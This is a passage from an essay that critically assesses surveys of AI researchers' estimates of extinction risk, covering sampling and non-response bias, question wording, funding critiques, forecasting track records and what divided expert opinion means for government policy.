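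Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe this century, a 25% chance that its developers then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it in time. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a 10% chance that all three happen. A machine-learning researcher may be the best judge of whether somebody will build such a system, but has no special knowledge of whether anyone would stop it in time.

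AI Impacts defines experts by where they have published. This rule is clear and anyone can check it, but it misses people whose employers don't let them publish. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts expects researchers at the companies building the most advanced models to be underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

Interviews with employees don't fill the gap. SMARTmania describes a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. But Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say and that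 safety staff are overrepresented.

In most climate surveys, agreement rises with specialization. The closest test in the AI surveys is a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. In 2023, those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Concern may rise slightly with attention to the subject, but the direction of cause is unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

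Groups chosen for their interest in the risk would be an even worse guide. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a version of AI Impacts' question to people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. Changes in the wording and answer format, and the two years between the surveys, explain some of that gap, but much of it probably reflects who chose to come. A survey of AI safety specialists would have the same problem, since many of them presumably chose the field because they were worried.

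Selection could also affect machine-learning researchers as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on risk estimates is unclear, because someone who expects very capable AI has more reason to fear it but may also trust the people building it.

### The nine in ten who did not reply

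With a 10% response rate, anywhere from 5% to 95% of all invited researchers could put the chance at 10% or more. As with the 2008 climate survey, it is more useful to ask how unequal the response rates would have to be. The table uses the 51% from 2024 and an overall response rate of about 10%.

| Response rate of those who give 10% or more | Response rate of everyone else | True share who would give 10% or more |
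|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 26% |
| 15% | 8% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 51% |
| 8% | 16% | 68% |

If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, the true figure would be about a third instead of a half. Correcting for the same imbalance would lower the 2008 figure for climate specialists only from 95% to 90%. Uneven response rates distort results much more when opinion is evenly divided than when it is nearly unanimous. AI surveys have had lower response rates than climate surveys did, although they need higher ones for this reason.

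In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a factor of three, which would have cut the share who gave at least 10% in 2023 from about 40% to about 20%. He thought a factor that large was implausible because AI Impacts had presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

AI Impacts has several other reasons to think the bias is small. It didn't mention risk in the invitation, paid respondents $50, and sent many reminders. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit because of the questions about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but most of them probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up.

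The survey also gathered information about people who hadn't replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Their underrepresentation would make the published probabilities too low.

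The best evidence is the 5% median among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. It shows that committed worriers didn't produce the 2023 result by themselves. It is weaker evidence about the researchers who ignored the invitation, who could differ from uninterested respondents. Because 5% is such a common answer, two groups could also share that median and still differ a good deal.

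AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change, which would be worth doing. A cheaper check is to compare early and late replies, as Vickers and colleagues did.

### Small changes in wording

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. One is about future AI advances in general, another adds a time limit of 100 years, and the third is about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. Two of the 2023 medians were 5% and one was 10%. Going by the order in which AI Impacts lists them, the 10% is for the version about losing control.

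The median for losing control of AI shouldn't be the higher one, because that is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each version, and so many gave round numbers that a modest difference between the groups could move the median from 5% to 10%. But AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022, so it probably isn't chance. Describing a specific danger may make it easier to imagine, and so make it seem more likely.

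Answers about dates are more inconsistent. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date was 2098 for automating every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

In the most extreme example, a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning kills someone, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This lowered the group's estimates of the probability of extinction by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, a median of 5% would become roughly 1 in 20 million.

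AI Impacts replies that a person who means 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the many answers well above 10% can't all be attempts to express tiny numbers. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject don't give lower answers. These are good reasons to doubt that the true median is near zero, but they don't show that the ordinary question measures it accurately. Asking a random third of AI researchers the "1 in X" version would show how much the format affects their answers.

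A survey's author can also change the claim after collecting the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of fellow panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist could think rapid progress quite likely and still expect few colleagues to recognize it. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute restored the original wording after a critic, titotal, pointed out the difference.

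Even the standard question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts admits that it doesn't know how respondents' probability divides between the two. It suspects that the share for literal extinction is low, since some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments. "Researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" is therefore another case of substituting a narrower claim for the one surveyed.

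### Funding and forecasting skill

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the wording of the 2023 survey's questions and links interest in such questions to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. It also cites critics who think, as critics of the pause letter do, that this focus distracts from present harm.

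AI Impacts responds to suspicion about its funding by saying that money for such work is easy to find, so it has no need to please anyone. Much of the money pays respondents, which reduces the bias critics worry about. In 2022, AI Impacts varied the affiliations and logos on its invitations, including those of organizations known for their concern about AI, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though it concedes this wasn't a careful experiment.

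Those replies deal reasonably well with the charge that funders influenced the answers, but funders could still influence which questions researchers get to ask. AI Impacts did ask about everyday harms, and its respondents ranked false information well above runaway AI, but newspapers quote the extinction figure instead.

The respondents' skill at forecasting is a harder problem, and some of their predictions have already failed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one edition of the test soon after the survey closed.

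The AI Impacts dates have moved in the same direction. Respondents put human-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time. The other 19 are a change in forecasts, though partly among different people, because AI Impacts expanded its list from two venues to six in 2023.

Researchers who underestimate progress may also underestimate the danger, if faster progress leaves less time for precautions. But skill at predicting test scores might have little to do with skill at predicting catastrophes. Forecasters learn from feedback, and they have had none on predictions of human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports wide disagreement even on a question that will be answered. In a 2025 survey, one quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving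 one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

### What divided opinion is worth to a government

AI Impacts defends its surveys on two grounds, without claiming that the respondents' forecasts are reliable. The first is that the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. It also argues that governments have to act on some view of the future whether or not anyone has a good model of it, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guess of one official.

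Researchers who disagree about a probability can still agree about what to do. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% risk, eight of the ten invented researchers should support it, though their estimates run from 1% to 75%. A government considering that precaution doesn't need a consensus on the number. If another precaution is worth taking only at a risk of 20% or more, just three of the ten should support it.

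The opposing case is that it's too early to poll AI researchers on this question, just as a poll of American geologists in the 1940s would have been a poor guide to whether continents move. Researchers give inconsistent answers to slightly different versions of the question and have no record of success with similar ones. They also don't share a method for answering it, and Miller's first condition for a meaningful consensus was shared standards of evidence.

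Because of this second argument, I don't think 10% can be treated as an estimate of the risk. The argument is compatible with the narrower claim that people who work on AI haven't ruled out a catastrophe, but that claim is weaker than it sounds. Respondents may answer "5%" to an unfamiliar question as a polite way to say "I don't know", and they can fail to rule out a catastrophe without having found evidence for one.

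The surveys also don't clearly show what governments should do. Portfolio reports that 34% of the 2024 respondents would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than its current pace over the next five years, 29% if it kept the current pace and 34% if it developed more slowly.
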